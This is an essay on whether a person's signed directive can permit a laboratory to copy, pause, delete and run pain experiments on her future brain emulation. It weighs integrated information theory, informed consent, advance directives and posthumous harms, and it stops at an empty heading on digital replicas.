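# Consenting in advance to how one's brain emulation is treated

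## A signed directive for a future brain emulation

A brain emulation is a computer model of one particular brain, detailed enough to think and behave as that brain would. Nobody has built one of a human being. If somebody does, the model will have the memories, habits and opinions of the person whose brain it reproduces. Before a laboratory scans their brain, that person may have firm views about what others can do with the emulation. They might put those views in a directive, a document in which the person who signs it (the signer) gives instructions and permissions for their future emulation.

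A directive might let the laboratory copy the emulation, pause it, delete it or experiment on it. Whether a signature can make those acts permissible depends partly on the nature of consent and partly on who, if anyone, the emulation is.

A directive is a hard case when its signer expects the emulation to feel nothing. Integrated information theory (IIT), a scientific theory of consciousness, identifies experience (there being something it is like to be a system) with a physical system's integrated power to act causally on itself. On that theory, even a flawless emulation on a conventional computer would have no experience. Someone who accepts IIT can therefore sign away protections for the emulation that they would insist on for themselves. If IIT is false, the emulation may feel everything done to it under the directive.

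### From a brain to a running model

In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) define an emulation as a model that reproduces the brain's internal causal workings at some chosen level of detail, and so behaves as the original did for the same underlying reasons. They call a model that only matches the outputs a simulation, and give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the language model would most likely make something up, whereas an emulation would draw on the memory trace or report that it had none. The difference matters for directives because an accurate emulation of a signer would normally remember deciding to sign.

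Emulating a human brain would begin with preserving it. In *Biostasis*, a research roadmap for preserving people in the hope of reviving them later, McKenzie, Wowk and colleagues (2024) report that in every jurisdiction they know of, a team must wait until a health professional has pronounced legal death after cardiac arrest. The brain deteriorates after the arrest, and after a long delay preserving fluids may no longer pass through its blood vessels. One method, cryopreservation, fills the tissue with antifreeze compounds and cools it to a glassy state without forming ice crystals, but the compounds are toxic and hard to distribute. The other, chemical fixation, uses formaldehyde or glutaraldehyde to lock proteins in place, which preserves the fine structure very well but alters the chemistry. Nobody can currently reverse either procedure in a human being, but that may not matter much for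 an emulation, since the scan needs a readable structure rather than a living brain.

The scan destroys the brain. Technicians cut the fixed tissue into sections a few tens of nanometres thick, photograph each one with an electron microscope, and use software to trace every nerve fibre from section to section. People then correct the software's mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that images of a whole human brain would fill 2 to 2.8 billion terabytes. Errors in the map could change the emulated person. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, point out that if synaptic connections hold a person's memories, synapses missed in the reconstruction could erase or distort some of them, leaving the emulation with something like amnesia.

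To turn a map of the brain's wiring into a working model, modellers have to add an equation for each neuron and a strength for each synapse, and electron microscopy supplies little of the molecular information needed to determine them. One remedy is to record the brain's activity while the person is alive and tune the model until it reproduces the recordings. But researchers record single neurons in people only in clinical settings and from very small volumes of tissue. The model also needs a simulated or robotic body to supply sights, sounds and bodily signals and to carry out movements.

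Even with a complete map of the brain's connections, building a model takes a good deal of guesswork. An article in Russian, Троицкий вариант — Наука's *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), examines a fruit-fly model that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024. They took the connections and the number of contacts between each pair of cells from the measured map. A machine-learning system had predicted the chemical transmitter at each synapse from images. They gave every neuron the same firing threshold, time constants and membrane resistance, because nobody can measure these cell by cell. When they fed current into the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread across several synapses to MN9, the motor neuron that extends the fly's proboscis. A real fly also extends its proboscis when it encounters something sweet. The team then used light in living flies to switch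 on the cells that the model had picked out. Some of the predictions held and others failed.

### How far the work had got by late 2026

The largest whole brain mapped down to its synapses so far is a male fruit fly's. An international team published the map, which covers 166,700 neurons in the brain and nerve cord, in September 2026. The work took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026). Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* reports that the scientists' next targets are the brains of very small fish.

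Only fragments of mammalian brains have been reconstructed. Zanichelli and colleagues list a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, roughly 0.2% of the mouse's brain, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, or some 0.00007% of the brain it came from. Researchers had fully proofread 104 of the roughly 16,000 cells they identified in it.

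Simulations have reached far larger numbers of neurons and synapses without copying an individual brain. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, ran a network the size of a whole human brain, with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, on a supercomputer in Shenzhen. But they derived its wiring from magnetic resonance imaging, which is much too coarse to show single synapses, and their program generates synapses as it runs instead of looking up measured ones. The largest detailed simulation of a mouse cortex had 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses and ran on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* recounts that its makers built it from databases of cell types and connections, so it is not a model of one particular mouse.

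In *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from smaller runs and expect that a network of 20 billion neurons, about as many as the human cortex contains, would fit on the European supercomputer JUPITER. Tangermann's *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer* quotes Thomas Nowotny of the University of Sussex on the project. Nowotny grants that researchers may manage brain-sized simulations but says "we can't make simulations of the brain."

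The nearest thing to a working emulation is again a fly. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems announced that it had connected a model of a fruit fly's brain, with over 125,000 neurons, to a simulated body, and its video shows the fly walking, grooming and feeding. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the brain model is based on Shiu's 2024 work and that Eon had not released the new part, the link between brain and body. Outsiders therefore had to rely on the company's account of that link. The brain model presumably kept the uniform thresholds of the 2024 version.

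Emulating a human brain will take much longer. Scientists at Stanford plan to spend five years collecting data for a "digital twin" of the human brain, but The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports open questions about whether the result will be feasible or useful. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay by someone who spent a year studying the field, is more hopeful. Its author found the idea absurd in 2023, when the Wellcome Trust estimated that human proofreading for a single mouse connectome would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. After advances in microscopy and tracing software, the author thinks about $100 million and five years might be enough to map a whole mouse brain, and expects a human brain to run on a computer within a few decades, though not in the next few years. People can already arrange for preservation, so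 a directive might remain on file for decades before anyone could act on it.

### Mara's directive

Suppose the technology arrives. Mara, a neuroscientist, is 95% confident that IIT is true. She arranges for a laboratory to preserve and scan her brain after her death and to build an emulation from the scan. She also signs a directive that allows the laboratory to make up to 100 copies of the emulation, pause them at will, delete them after each run, and use them in experiments, including research on pain.

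Mara signed the directive because some studies of severe pain could greatly help patients, but no ethics committee would allow them on a living volunteer. She expects that running them on her emulation will hurt nobody because it will not be conscious. She gives a 5% chance that IIT is false. If it is, the emulation might or might not feel pain, since ruling out IIT would not show which other theory is true.

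Copying means starting another emulation from a saved state, so that two or more emulations share a past but form separate memories from then on. Pausing means halting the computation and storing its state. When the laboratory resumes the run, the emulation continues from the same point and can detect the gap only through changes in its surroundings. Deletion means permanently erasing an emulation's current state. Experimentation means altering the emulation, its inputs or its surroundings to study how it responds. In pain research, the laboratory would stimulate the modelled pathways that carry signals of injury, then record what the emulation does and what it reports.

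Deletion "after each run" would still let the laboratory keep the original scan and start another emulation from it. The new emulation would have Mara's memories up to her death but none from the previous run. This amounts to a rollback, which restores an emulation to an earlier saved state and erases whatever it has thought and said since. Unless the directive counts every restart as a new copy, the laboratory could also start, study and erase thousands of emulations under a limit of 100 copies, as long as no more than 100 existed at once.

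### What informed consent requires

Medical ethics ordinarily sets four conditions for informed consent. The first is disclosure, so the laboratory must tell Mara what it proposes to do, the known risks and the alternatives. She must then understand this information, including that the emulation would remember her life and would appear to object to pain as she would. Her decision must also be voluntary, which rules out coercion and manipulation. If the laboratory offered free preservation only to people who agreed to pain research, it would need to be examined more closely whether her decision was voluntary. Finally, she must have capacity, which is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a decision.

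A neuroscientist with good advice and time to think can plausibly meet all four conditions on the day she signs. Disclosure is the doubtful one, because nobody can tell her for certain whether the emulation will feel anything.

Informed consent also rests on the assumption that the person consenting is the one who will undergo the procedure. In a hospital this is nearly always true, so checking that she is informed and competent does much to protect the person at risk. Here the checks apply to Mara, even though the experiments are done on the emulation.

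### The medical advance directive, and where it stops fitting

Medicine has a way for people to decide about treatment in advance. A man in the early stages of dementia might write that, if he later develops pneumonia, he does not want doctors to put him on a ventilator. If he is in hospital with pneumonia years later, his doctors first establish whether he can make the decision himself. If he can, they ask him instead of using the document. If he cannot, they check that he had capacity when he wrote it, that he has not withdrawn it, and that it covers this treatment in these circumstances. If so, they follow it. Philosophers use the term "precedent autonomy" for the authority that a person's earlier competent decisions have over their later life. In the ordinary case, no competent present decision conflicts with the earlier one, because the patient can no longer make one.

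The Mental Capacity Act 2005 sets out this order of events for England and Wales. An advance decision does not apply while the patient has capacity to decide about the treatment in question. Advance decisions under the Act can also only refuse treatment, whereas Mara's directive invites research that has no prospect of benefiting the emulation.

The larger mismatch is that a medical directive normally takes effect only once the patient loses capacity, while an accurate emulation of Mara would have capacity from its first moment. It could understand the planned experiment, weigh the reasons for and against it, and state a decision as well as Mara ever could. It could also ask the laboratory to stop. Under the ordinary rule, a doctor would set the directive aside and ask the patient, who in this case is the emulation.

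IIT alone does not solve this problem. Doctors judge capacity by what a patient can do with information, and an emulation that behaves as Mara would can do everything they look for, whether or not it feels anything. Mara's best reply is that capacity calls for respect only in a being with moral status, meaning one that matters morally for its own sake, and that nothing without experience has moral status. But then her defence depends on the emulation's lack of experience, so her signature adds much less than it seemed to.

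The medical model suits a poor emulation better than a successful one. If the reconstruction missed so many synapses that the emulation woke confused and could not keep a question in mind, it could not make a competent decision, and Mara's earlier decision might be the best guide available.

### Three views of what the signature does

People who disagree about Mara's directive may disagree about what she did by signing it. Mara thinks she disposed of data, much as a will disposes of private papers, because the emulation will not be someone the laboratory could wrong. Someone who thinks the emulation would be Mara, living on in another form, will say she made a decision about her own future. Someone who thinks it would be a different individual who starts out with her memories will say she tried to consent for someone else without the authority to do so.

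Few authors have written specifically about such directives. Zanichelli and colleagues leave ethics, consciousness and the preservation of personality out of their study, and McKenzie and colleagues refer readers elsewhere for the ethics of biostasis. Linssen and Koene call for legal and ethical standards, but these would cover the fidelity of emulations. They also assume that an emulation would have sensations, which Mara denies.

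Most of the argument has to come from medical ethics and the philosophy of personal identity. Medical ethicists have argued for decades about people who decide now for a later self who will be ill or demented. Philosophers of personal identity have worked through imaginary cases of branching, in which one person's mental life continues in two or more successors at once. Both bodies of work need adapting. A directive for dementia applies to one patient who is no longer competent, while a directive for emulation could apply to many competent people at once. The philosophers' branching cases seldom include a directive signed beforehand.

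## Why integrated information theory says a digital emulation feels nothing

Mara's expectation that her emulation will feel nothing comes from IIT. Giulio Tononi, a psychiatrist and neuroscientist at the University of Wisconsin, first published the theory in 2004 and has revised it several times since. Under the theory, a silicon machine could have a rich inner life if its parts acted on one another in the right way, but the parts of a conventional computer do not.

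### From experience to physical requirements

Tononi begins with experience and asks what a physical thing must be like to have it, whereas many theories of consciousness begin with the brain and look for the processes that accompany experience. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, start from the fact that experience exists, which nobody can doubt without having the experience of doubting. They then list five properties, or axioms, that they think every conceivable experience must have. They match each axiom to a postulate, which is a requirement on the physical basis of the experience.

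| Axiom | Every experience ... | Its physical basis must ... |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsicality | exists for the one who has it | act on itself, and not only on other things |
| Information | is this experience and no other | pick out a specific cause and a specific effect by being in its present state |
| Integration | is a single whole | do so as a whole that nobody could divide without loss |
| Exclusion | has definite borders | consist of a definite set of units, no more and no fewer |
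| Composition | has structure | contain smaller groups of units with overlapping causes and effects of their own |

In IIT, a thing exists physically if it has cause-effect power, meaning that other things can affect it and it can affect other things. To measure this power, an investigator would put a system's units into every possible state and record what follows each time. All of IIT's calculations start from the resulting table of probabilities.

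Albantakis and colleagues describe the step from axioms to postulates as an inference to a good explanation, not a deduction. A critic can agree that every experience is a single whole and still doubt that its physical basis must be causally indivisible. Much of the disagreement about simulated brains comes from this step.

### Two units that affect each other, and two that do not

Two switches, A and B, are enough to show how IIT measures integration. Each is either on or off, and both update at every tick of a clock. In a crossed pair, each switch takes on the state the other just had. In a separate pair, each switch keeps its own state. Both switches start on.

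IIT first measures how strongly the present state determines the next one. It takes the probability of the next state given the present one, p, and compares it with the probability of reaching that state from a random starting point:

intrinsic information = p × log₂(p ÷ chance)

Both units of the crossed pair will certainly be on at the next tick, so p is 1. The two units have four joint states, and a random start leads to both being on a quarter of the time. The result is 1 × log₂(4), or 2 bits, and the separate pair has the same score. Working backwards from the present state to its cause also gives 2 bits for each pair.

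The difference appears when an investigator cuts each pair in two and replaces any influence across the cut with random noise. In the crossed pair, each unit becomes equally likely to be on or off next, so the probability that both will be on drops from 1 to 1/4, and both bits are lost. Cutting only the link from A to B still loses 1 bit, because B becomes random while A does not. Cutting the separate pair changes nothing, because its units never influenced each other.

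System integrated information, written φs, is roughly how much a system loses under the cut that damages it least. It is above zero for the crossed pair and zero for the separate pair. Each unit of the separate pair determines its own next state, so each has a little integrated information by itself. Under IIT, the separate pair is therefore two minimal systems rather than one larger one.

Influence in one direction is not enough either. If B copied A's state but A's state did not depend on B's, a cut from B to A would change nothing, and φs would again be zero. IIT therefore implies that any feed-forward network, in which signals pass from input to output and never return, has no experience.

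Larger systems contain many overlapping sets of units with some integrated information (φs). Under IIT, only the overlapping set with the highest φs, called the complex, has an experience. Albantakis and colleagues give an example with three interacting units. One unit alone has a φs of 0.04, that unit and a neighbour have 0.17, and all three have 0.13. The pair is therefore the complex, and the single unit and the trio have no experiences of their own.

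Once investigators have found a complex, they can calculate a second quantity, Φ. They look at every group of units inside the complex, find the causes and effects that the group has as a whole, and note where these overlap. Φ is the sum of the integrated information in these causes, effects and overlaps. It measures how much experience there is, while the pattern of causes, effects and overlaps determines what the experience is like. On this account, a burning pain feels different from the sight of a blue sky because the two patterns differ.

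### Why the program makes no difference

In Mara's brain, neurons act physically on other neurons, and many of the pathways loop back. In an emulation on a conventional computer, two connected neurons are numbers in memory that don't act on each other. The processor fetches them along with an instruction, calculates new values and writes them back. All influence between the modelled neurons passes through this shared hardware, which would process payroll figures in the same way. Engineers call this design, in which a processor runs a stored program, a von Neumann architecture.

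IIT applies to the machine's physical units, such as its logic gates. Loading a different program changes the states of those units but not their wiring. According to IIT, even an enormous Φ calculated for the network of modelled neurons would describe a brain wired like that network, not the computer.

*Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) tests this reasoning on systems small enough to analyse. *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2025) summarises the method and results. The researchers took a target system of four on-off units that influence one another and designed a simple computer of 117 units to simulate it. The computer has registers for data and program, a clock, and a multiplexer that selects the next value. It needs eight updates to work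 out one step of the target, but it reproduces the target's sequence of states for as long as both systems run.

The four target units formed a single complex, with a high Φ for a system of that size. The computer as a whole had a φs of zero and broke up into 24 small complexes, none with a Φ above 6. The team then switched to a target with different internal connections, which the computer simulated just as accurately. The target's pattern of causes and effects changed a great deal, but the computer's small complexes stayed much the same.

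IIT allows a group of small parts, such as the molecules in a neuron, to count as one larger unit if that raises φs and the group has integrated cause-effect power of its own. Marshall and colleagues report that no grouping of the computer's logic gates recovers the four units of the target, because the groups that meet these conditions do not match the units the computer is simulating. The shared pathways also prevent a large complex from forming at any scale.

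These calculations work out what IIT implies, so they give no evidence that IIT is true. They also cover a machine with only 117 parts, though Marshall and colleagues argue that the same architecture would fragment at any size, because the bottlenecks remain however much memory an engineer adds. Nobody can check this directly on a supercomputer, since φs can't feasibly be calculated exactly for large networks. Findlay and colleagues conclude only that a computer could "possibly" simulate all our neurons without reproducing our experience.

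### What Mara is committed to

Tononi and his frequent collaborator, the neuroscientist Christof Koch, wrote that digital computers would experience "next to nothing" even while running faithful simulations of the human brain (Tononi and Koch, 2015). When an interviewer for Communications of the ACM asked Koch about a supercomputer that simulated a brain in full biological detail, he said that the machine's integrated information would be minute whether it simulated a brain, forecast the weather or played poker.

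If IIT is true, the laboratory's computer probably contains a vast number of tiny complexes, each with some trace of experience. None of them is Mara's emulation, and they do not add up to a larger experience because the machine as a whole is not a complex. They would be much the same if the computer were running accounting software instead of the emulation.

According to IIT, Mara's emulation would feel no pain. When the laboratory stimulates the modelled pain pathways, the numbers in memory change as the activity in her brain would have changed. But IIT ties the feeling of pain to a particular pattern of physical causes and effects, and no part of the computer has that pattern. *Intrinsic meaning, perception, and matching (2024)*, another paper in the IIT tradition, extends the point to everything else a person can feel. It argues that computers that behaved exactly like us would have no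 goals of their own, and that nothing would mean anything to them.

So when Mara says the emulation will feel nothing, she means that no subject in the machine has the experiences the emulation's behaviour suggests. She can say this even if the hardware contains some experience.

### The hardware could change the answer

In the same interview, Koch said that neuromorphic hardware, whose physical parts are connected like neurons, might become conscious. Its parts can act on one another directly and in parallel, without the central bottlenecks that break up a conventional computer. If the laboratory moved Mara's emulation to such a machine, the emulation might remember and say all the same things as before, but IIT could imply that it now felt something.

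The theory's proponents have not shown that this would happen. Marshall and colleagues propose to model a neuromorphic computer while it simulates a small target, as Findlay and colleagues did with a conventional computer. They allow that the hardware might have little integrated information. It might instead have a rich pattern of causes and effects that matches the target's, in which case the emulation could feel much as Mara would. Or the pattern might be rich but unrelated to the target's. Then something in the machine would have experiences, but the emulation's words and behaviour would not indicate what they were.

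Under IIT, whether an emulation on a neuromorphic chip feels anything depends on the chip's circuits, which the label "neuromorphic" does not specify. Some neuromorphic chips give each modelled neuron its own analogue circuit. Others have small digital cores that each update many neurons in turn, which brings back the shared pathways on a smaller scale.

Mara has not seen one, and her directive does not mention hardware. By the time anyone can build the emulation, engineers may prefer brain-like chips for reasons unrelated to consciousness, such as lower power use.

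She may therefore be underestimating the risk. Her 5% covers only the chance that IIT is false, but the emulation could also feel pain if IIT is true. Suppose she thought there was a one-in-five chance that the laboratory would use hardware on which the emulation would have her kind of experience according to IIT. The probability that IIT is true and the laboratory uses such hardware would be 0.95 × 0.2, or 19%, nearly four times the 5% that worried her. The one-in-five figure is invented, but her estimate should include some probability of this kind unless the directive restricts the hardware.

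### What the brain studies support

Mara's 95% also needs evidence. Marshall and colleagues point to facts about the brain that IIT explains well. The cerebellum has more neurons than the cortex, yet people can be conscious without it. Its circuits are modular and mostly feed-forward, so according to IIT they have little integrated information. In deep sleep the brain stays active, but slow waves interrupt the chains of cause and effect, and experience often fades.

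Researchers inspired by IIT also developed a clinical test, the perturbational complexity index. A magnetic pulse disturbs the brain, electrodes on the scalp record the response, and an algorithm scores its complexity. The score reliably separates conscious from unconscious states in sleep, under anaesthesia and after brain injury. This is the theory's best practical result, but the index does not measure φs, and Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that proponents of many newer theories claim to explain the same balance of variety and unity. A functionalist can also explain the cerebellum by arguing that it does not carry out the functions that matter for consciousness.

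A harder test, published in *Nature*, compared IIT with a leading rival, global neuronal workspace theory (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025, *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*). According to that theory, a person becomes conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, with the prefrontal cortex in a central role. Supporters of both theories, including Tononi and Koch, helped to agree the predictions and the criteria for failure in advance. Researchers committed to neither theory collected and analysed the data.

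The 256 participants watched faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes appear for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. The teams scanned 120 of them with functional MRI, recorded magnetic fields from the brains of 102, and took readings from electrodes inside the skulls of 34 patients.

IIT predicted that the contents of experience would be easiest to read from the back of the cortex, and that adding prefrontal activity would not help. Both predictions held, though the team had not counted them as critical for the theory. IIT also predicted activity that lasts as long as the person sees the image, which the electrode recordings partly supported. Of 657 electrodes at the back of the brain, 25 tracked how long the image was on screen, but information about which way a face was turned faded after half a second. The magnetic recordings supported neither theory on this point.

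The clearest failure was IIT's prediction of sustained synchrony between early visual areas and the areas that respond to faces or objects. The teams found only brief synchrony, mostly at lower frequencies than predicted and mostly explained by the initial response to the image. Using a different measure, they found connections for objects at the higher frequencies IIT predicted, but these were also brief.

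Workspace theory did no better. It predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when an image disappeared, but in the main analysis none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the expected pattern. *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a later outside assessment, notes that neither theory's central prediction was fully confirmed and that the team declined to give a verdict.

These results bear only indirectly on Mara's computer. Ferrante and colleagues tested where and when the activity behind experience should appear in a brain. They point out that the mathematical core of either theory is hard to test, and that its supporters could revise the biology and keep the core. The tests therefore could not have settled whether simulated brains feel anything, even if IIT had passed them all. The same limit will apply to the further tests in monkeys and mice that Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) describe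 in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*.

### The charge of pseudoscience

In September 2023, after early results from the human tests reached the press, more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter calling IIT pseudoscience. They complained that journalists were presenting it as a leading, well-tested theory when the experiments had tested only some of its claims about the brain. They also worried about its influence on decisions about coma patients, embryos and machines.

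The argument continued in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025, where critics repeated their objection that the theory's core claims cannot be tested empirically. Tononi and twelve colleagues replied in "Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness?" They described the dispute as one between those who start from experience and those who start from computation. They argued that those who start from computation will end up attributing consciousness to machines that only imitate it.

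Part of the hostility comes from what IIT implies about very simple systems. In *Giulio Tononi and Me*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls his argument that, under IIT, a plain error-correcting circuit would be far more conscious than a person if it were large enough. Tononi sent him a 14-page reply that accepted this kind of consequence. He argued that a large grid of simple units could be conscious while doing nothing intelligent, and that our intuitions about such cases are a poor guide.

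IIT holds that experience depends on a system's physical connections and not on what the system can do. This implies both that the grid is conscious and that the emulation feels nothing, so Mara cannot easily accept one conclusion and reject the other. If she finds a conscious grid absurd, she has a reason to doubt what IIT implies about her emulation.

### Functionalism and gradual replacement

Most opponents of IIT's view of computers are functionalists, who think that the right functional organisation suffices for a mind, whatever it runs on. *From cacophony to hierarchy (2026)*, a framework for assessing machine consciousness, explains that, on this view, a program has what consciousness requires if it reproduces the computation and the abstract causal organisation of a conscious system, even on a virtual machine. An accurate emulation of Mara would meet this condition.

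In a well-known argument that computers could have subjective experience, surgeons replace Mara's neurons one at a time with devices that send the same signals at the same moments. Her behaviour never changes, and at every stage she says that she feels as she always did. It seems incredible that her experience could fade while her thinking and her reports stayed the same. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence (2015)* uses variations on this case against IIT's treatment of digital computers. *Futures with Digital Minds (2025)*, a survey of expert opinion, includes a similar argument among the reasons for thinking that computers could have such experience.

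Defenders of IIT reply that the answer depends on the devices. If each one acts directly on its neighbours as a neuron does, and its insides are integrated enough for it to count as a unit, Mara's experience may survive the operation. If the devices are transmitters linked to one central computer, each replacement removes a piece of the complex that was having her experience, until the complex breaks up. Her reports continue because behaviour depends on function, which Findlay and colleagues' calculations separate from experience. Marshall and colleagues suggest that function and experience go together in human beings because of evolutionary pressures, which need not apply to a machine.

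The reply is consistent, but it implies that at the end of the operation, something with Mara's memories and powers of reasoning would sincerely report a vivid inner life and be wrong. For a functionalist, this is reason enough to reject the theory. Mara has already accepted this implication, since she expects her emulation to make the same false report.

### The unfolding argument

In 2019 Adrien Doerig and colleagues raised a different objection, the unfolding argument, in the journal *Consciousness and Cognition*. They note that scientists test theories of consciousness against what people report or do. A mathematician can convert any network with feedback loops into a feed-forward network by laying out each pass through the loops as a new layer. Over a finite period, the two networks give the same outputs for the same inputs. IIT implies that the looped network may be conscious and that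 the feed-forward one is not. But both networks give identical reports, so no experiment that relies on reports could confirm the difference. Doerig and colleagues conclude that theories like IIT are either false or outside science.

Similarly, an accurate emulation of Mara's brain will answer every question as she would, but IIT implies that only the brain feels anything.

IIT's defenders say that science doesn't have to test every case directly. Marshall and colleagues propose to test the theory on healthy adults, who know that they are conscious, and then extend it to cases where nobody can check. Physicists do something similar when they use a theory tested outside black holes to describe what happens inside them. On this approach, a twin's identical reports are no reason to think it has the same experiences.

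That answers the charge that IIT is unscientific better than it supports Mara's confidence. A rival theory could keep all of IIT's mathematics but allow the units to be modelled neurons as well as physical ones. The two theories would make the same predictions about a living brain, whose neurons are physical, but would disagree about whether Mara's emulation on a conventional computer feels anything. Tononi can object that modelled neurons exist only for a programmer who interprets the memory, and so fail the requirement that a conscious system must act on itself. But this objection relies on IIT's step from axioms to postulates, and Mara could not use any result from a human brain to decide between the two theories.

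## The view that the directive disposes of data, because no one is there

If IIT is true and the laboratory runs Mara's emulation on a conventional computer, the emulation is not conscious. Her directive then gives the laboratory permission to use data about her brain after her death, and there is nobody else for it to ask.

Some acts need a person's consent because they would otherwise wrong that person. A surgeon who operates without asking wrongs the patient, even if the operation goes well. This kind of wrong needs a victim, and according to IIT there is none in the computer, because the emulation is not a complex. Koch has compared this to a computer simulating a black hole, which does not bend the space around the computer. On this view, the laboratory harms nobody when it deletes the emulation or stimulates the modelled pain pathways.

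The emulation will ask the laboratory to stop. Mara can reply that she knew it would, and that its pleading is a sign that the model works. The pleading gives the laboratory no new evidence that anyone is suffering.

If the laboratory refuses to run the pain research out of concern for a subject who does not exist, patients whom the research could have helped will remain in pain.

### What the signature still does

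Even if nobody can wrong the emulation, the laboratory still needs a directive because of its obligations to Mara. Suppose it ignores her limit of 100 copies and makes 500. On this view it has wronged none of the copies, but it has broken the terms on which she handed over her brain.

A will works in a similar way. Franz Kafka asked his friend Max Brod to burn his manuscripts, and Brod published them. People still argue about whether Brod wronged Kafka, but nobody thinks he wronged the manuscripts. Tissue donation is also closely comparable. Under the Human Tissue Act 2004, a person in England can consent while alive to research on their tissue after death, and relatives cannot legally overrule them. The Act covers material that contains cells, so it would apply to Mara's preserved brain but not to the data from the scan.

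Mara has more at stake than most people who leave papers behind. She chose what to write in her diary, but the emulation also remembers what she left out. Suppose the laboratory lets a broadcaster question the emulation about her marriage. It would presumably guard her secrets as she did, but the interviewer could roll it back after each refusal and try a different approach. After a thousand attempts, the interviewer might well find the one that would have worked on Mara. Her directive permits experiments but doesn't mention interviews, so a careful version would need to say who may talk to the emulation and what they may publish.

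Her reputation is also at risk. Experimenters might alter a copy's modelled emotions and record it saying cruel things about her colleagues, and listeners might conclude that she had really thought those things. She also has wishes about her remains. She gave her brain to medical research and could reasonably object if the laboratory used the emulation to answer customer complaints.

All of this assumes that we can wrong the dead. Epicurus thought that death could not be bad for the person who dies, because by then no one is left for it to be bad for. In 1984 the philosopher George Pitcher answered that the victim of a posthumous harm is the person as they were when alive. If the laboratory betrays Mara's wishes in forty years, the living Mara was already someone whose trust would be betrayed, although no one could have known it. A reader who finds this strained can rely instead on the laboratory's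 promise to keep to certain terms, which it made in return for her brain.

Other people have interests that Mara's signature does not cover. Her brother may have told her in confidence about an addiction. The emulation contains her memory of that conversation, and she can waive only her own privacy. A similar case arose in genetics in 2013, when scientists published the genome of HeLa cells, which descend from a tumour that doctors had sampled from Henrietta Lacks in 1951 without asking her. Her family objected, partly because the sequence could reveal things about living relatives, and the scientists withdrew it until the family had agreed on who could see it.

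### What donors of cells consent to

Researchers already use donated cells to grow brain organoids, which might one day have experiences. These are balls of brain tissue, no bigger than a pea, grown from stem cells that are often made from a donor's skin or blood. Hardly any scientists think today's organoids feel anything, but IIT gives more reason for concern than most theories. In *The Donation of Human Biological Material for Brain Organoid Research*, Kataoka, Gyngell and colleagues (2024) note that under IIT even some current organoids might count as conscious if their activity is complex enough. Under IIT, then, Mara may have more reason to worry about an organoid grown from her skin cells than about an emulation that begs for mercy.

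Kataoka and colleagues want researchers to tell donors about two uncertainties. One is whether an organoid could be conscious, though they think researchers can currently describe this as very unlikely. The other is which kinds of consciousness matter morally, since an organoid might have experiences that are neither pleasant nor unpleasant. They also want researchers to ask donors to consent to each project separately. The usual alternative is broad consent, in which a donor agrees once to a wide range of future studies.

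But they think that even a perfectly informed donor's consent isn't enough on its own. A donor can accept risks to herself, such as a leak of her medical data. If an organoid can suffer, though, it is a third party, and the donor has no authority to accept that risk for it. They compare this to research that puts human cells into animals, where the donor agrees to the use of her cells but somebody else still has to review whether the research justifies harming the animals. In their view, the researchers must also treat the organoids appropriately.

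This limits how much the comparison with tissue donation helps Mara. A donor's permission is enough for ordinary tissue because nobody thinks the tissue can suffer. Before she can use the comparison, Mara has to show by other means that the emulation cannot suffer either.

Donors may also find it hard to withdraw completely. *Transparency and ongoing communication with participants in brain organoid research* (Cohn, Doerr and colleagues, 2025) reports recommendations that each had the support of at least nine of eleven specialists. They recommended that consent forms explain what brain organoids are, when the laboratory will share the cells, and how sharing affects withdrawal. A donor who withdraws can stop further distribution but cannot get back cells that other laboratories already have. The same would be true of Mara's scan, and files are much easier to copy than cells.

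The specialists disagreed on whether donors should be able to rule out particular uses, such as experiments on animals. Some worried that restrictions would make the cells less useful and that nobody could enforce them. A panel of seven people who had taken part in such research, or cared for a child who had, unanimously wanted donors to have the option.

Members of the public seem wary of broad consent too. In *Japanese attitudes toward cell donation in human brain organoid research*, Kataoka, Koike and Sawai (2025) asked 326 people whether they would donate to an institution that could make organoids from their cells without asking again. Only 15% said yes, 36% said no, and 37% said it would depend. The respondents came from a crowdsourcing site and 91% had never heard of brain organoids, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Many of those who refused wanted an explanation of the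 particular study first. *Japanese attitudes toward human brain organoid research* reports that some people wrongly believed an organoid inherits the donor's psychological traits. An emulation would have those traits, so people might be even warier of signing a broad directive.

Mara's permission to use copies "in experiments, including research on pain" is a broad consent, and once she is dead the laboratory can't ask her about each project. It could ask the emulation. Even if the emulation feels nothing, its answers are probably the best available evidence of what Mara would have said. If it says it would never have agreed to a proposed study, someone who holds the disposal view should take that answer seriously, for Mara's sake.

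### Digital replicas and chatbots of the dead

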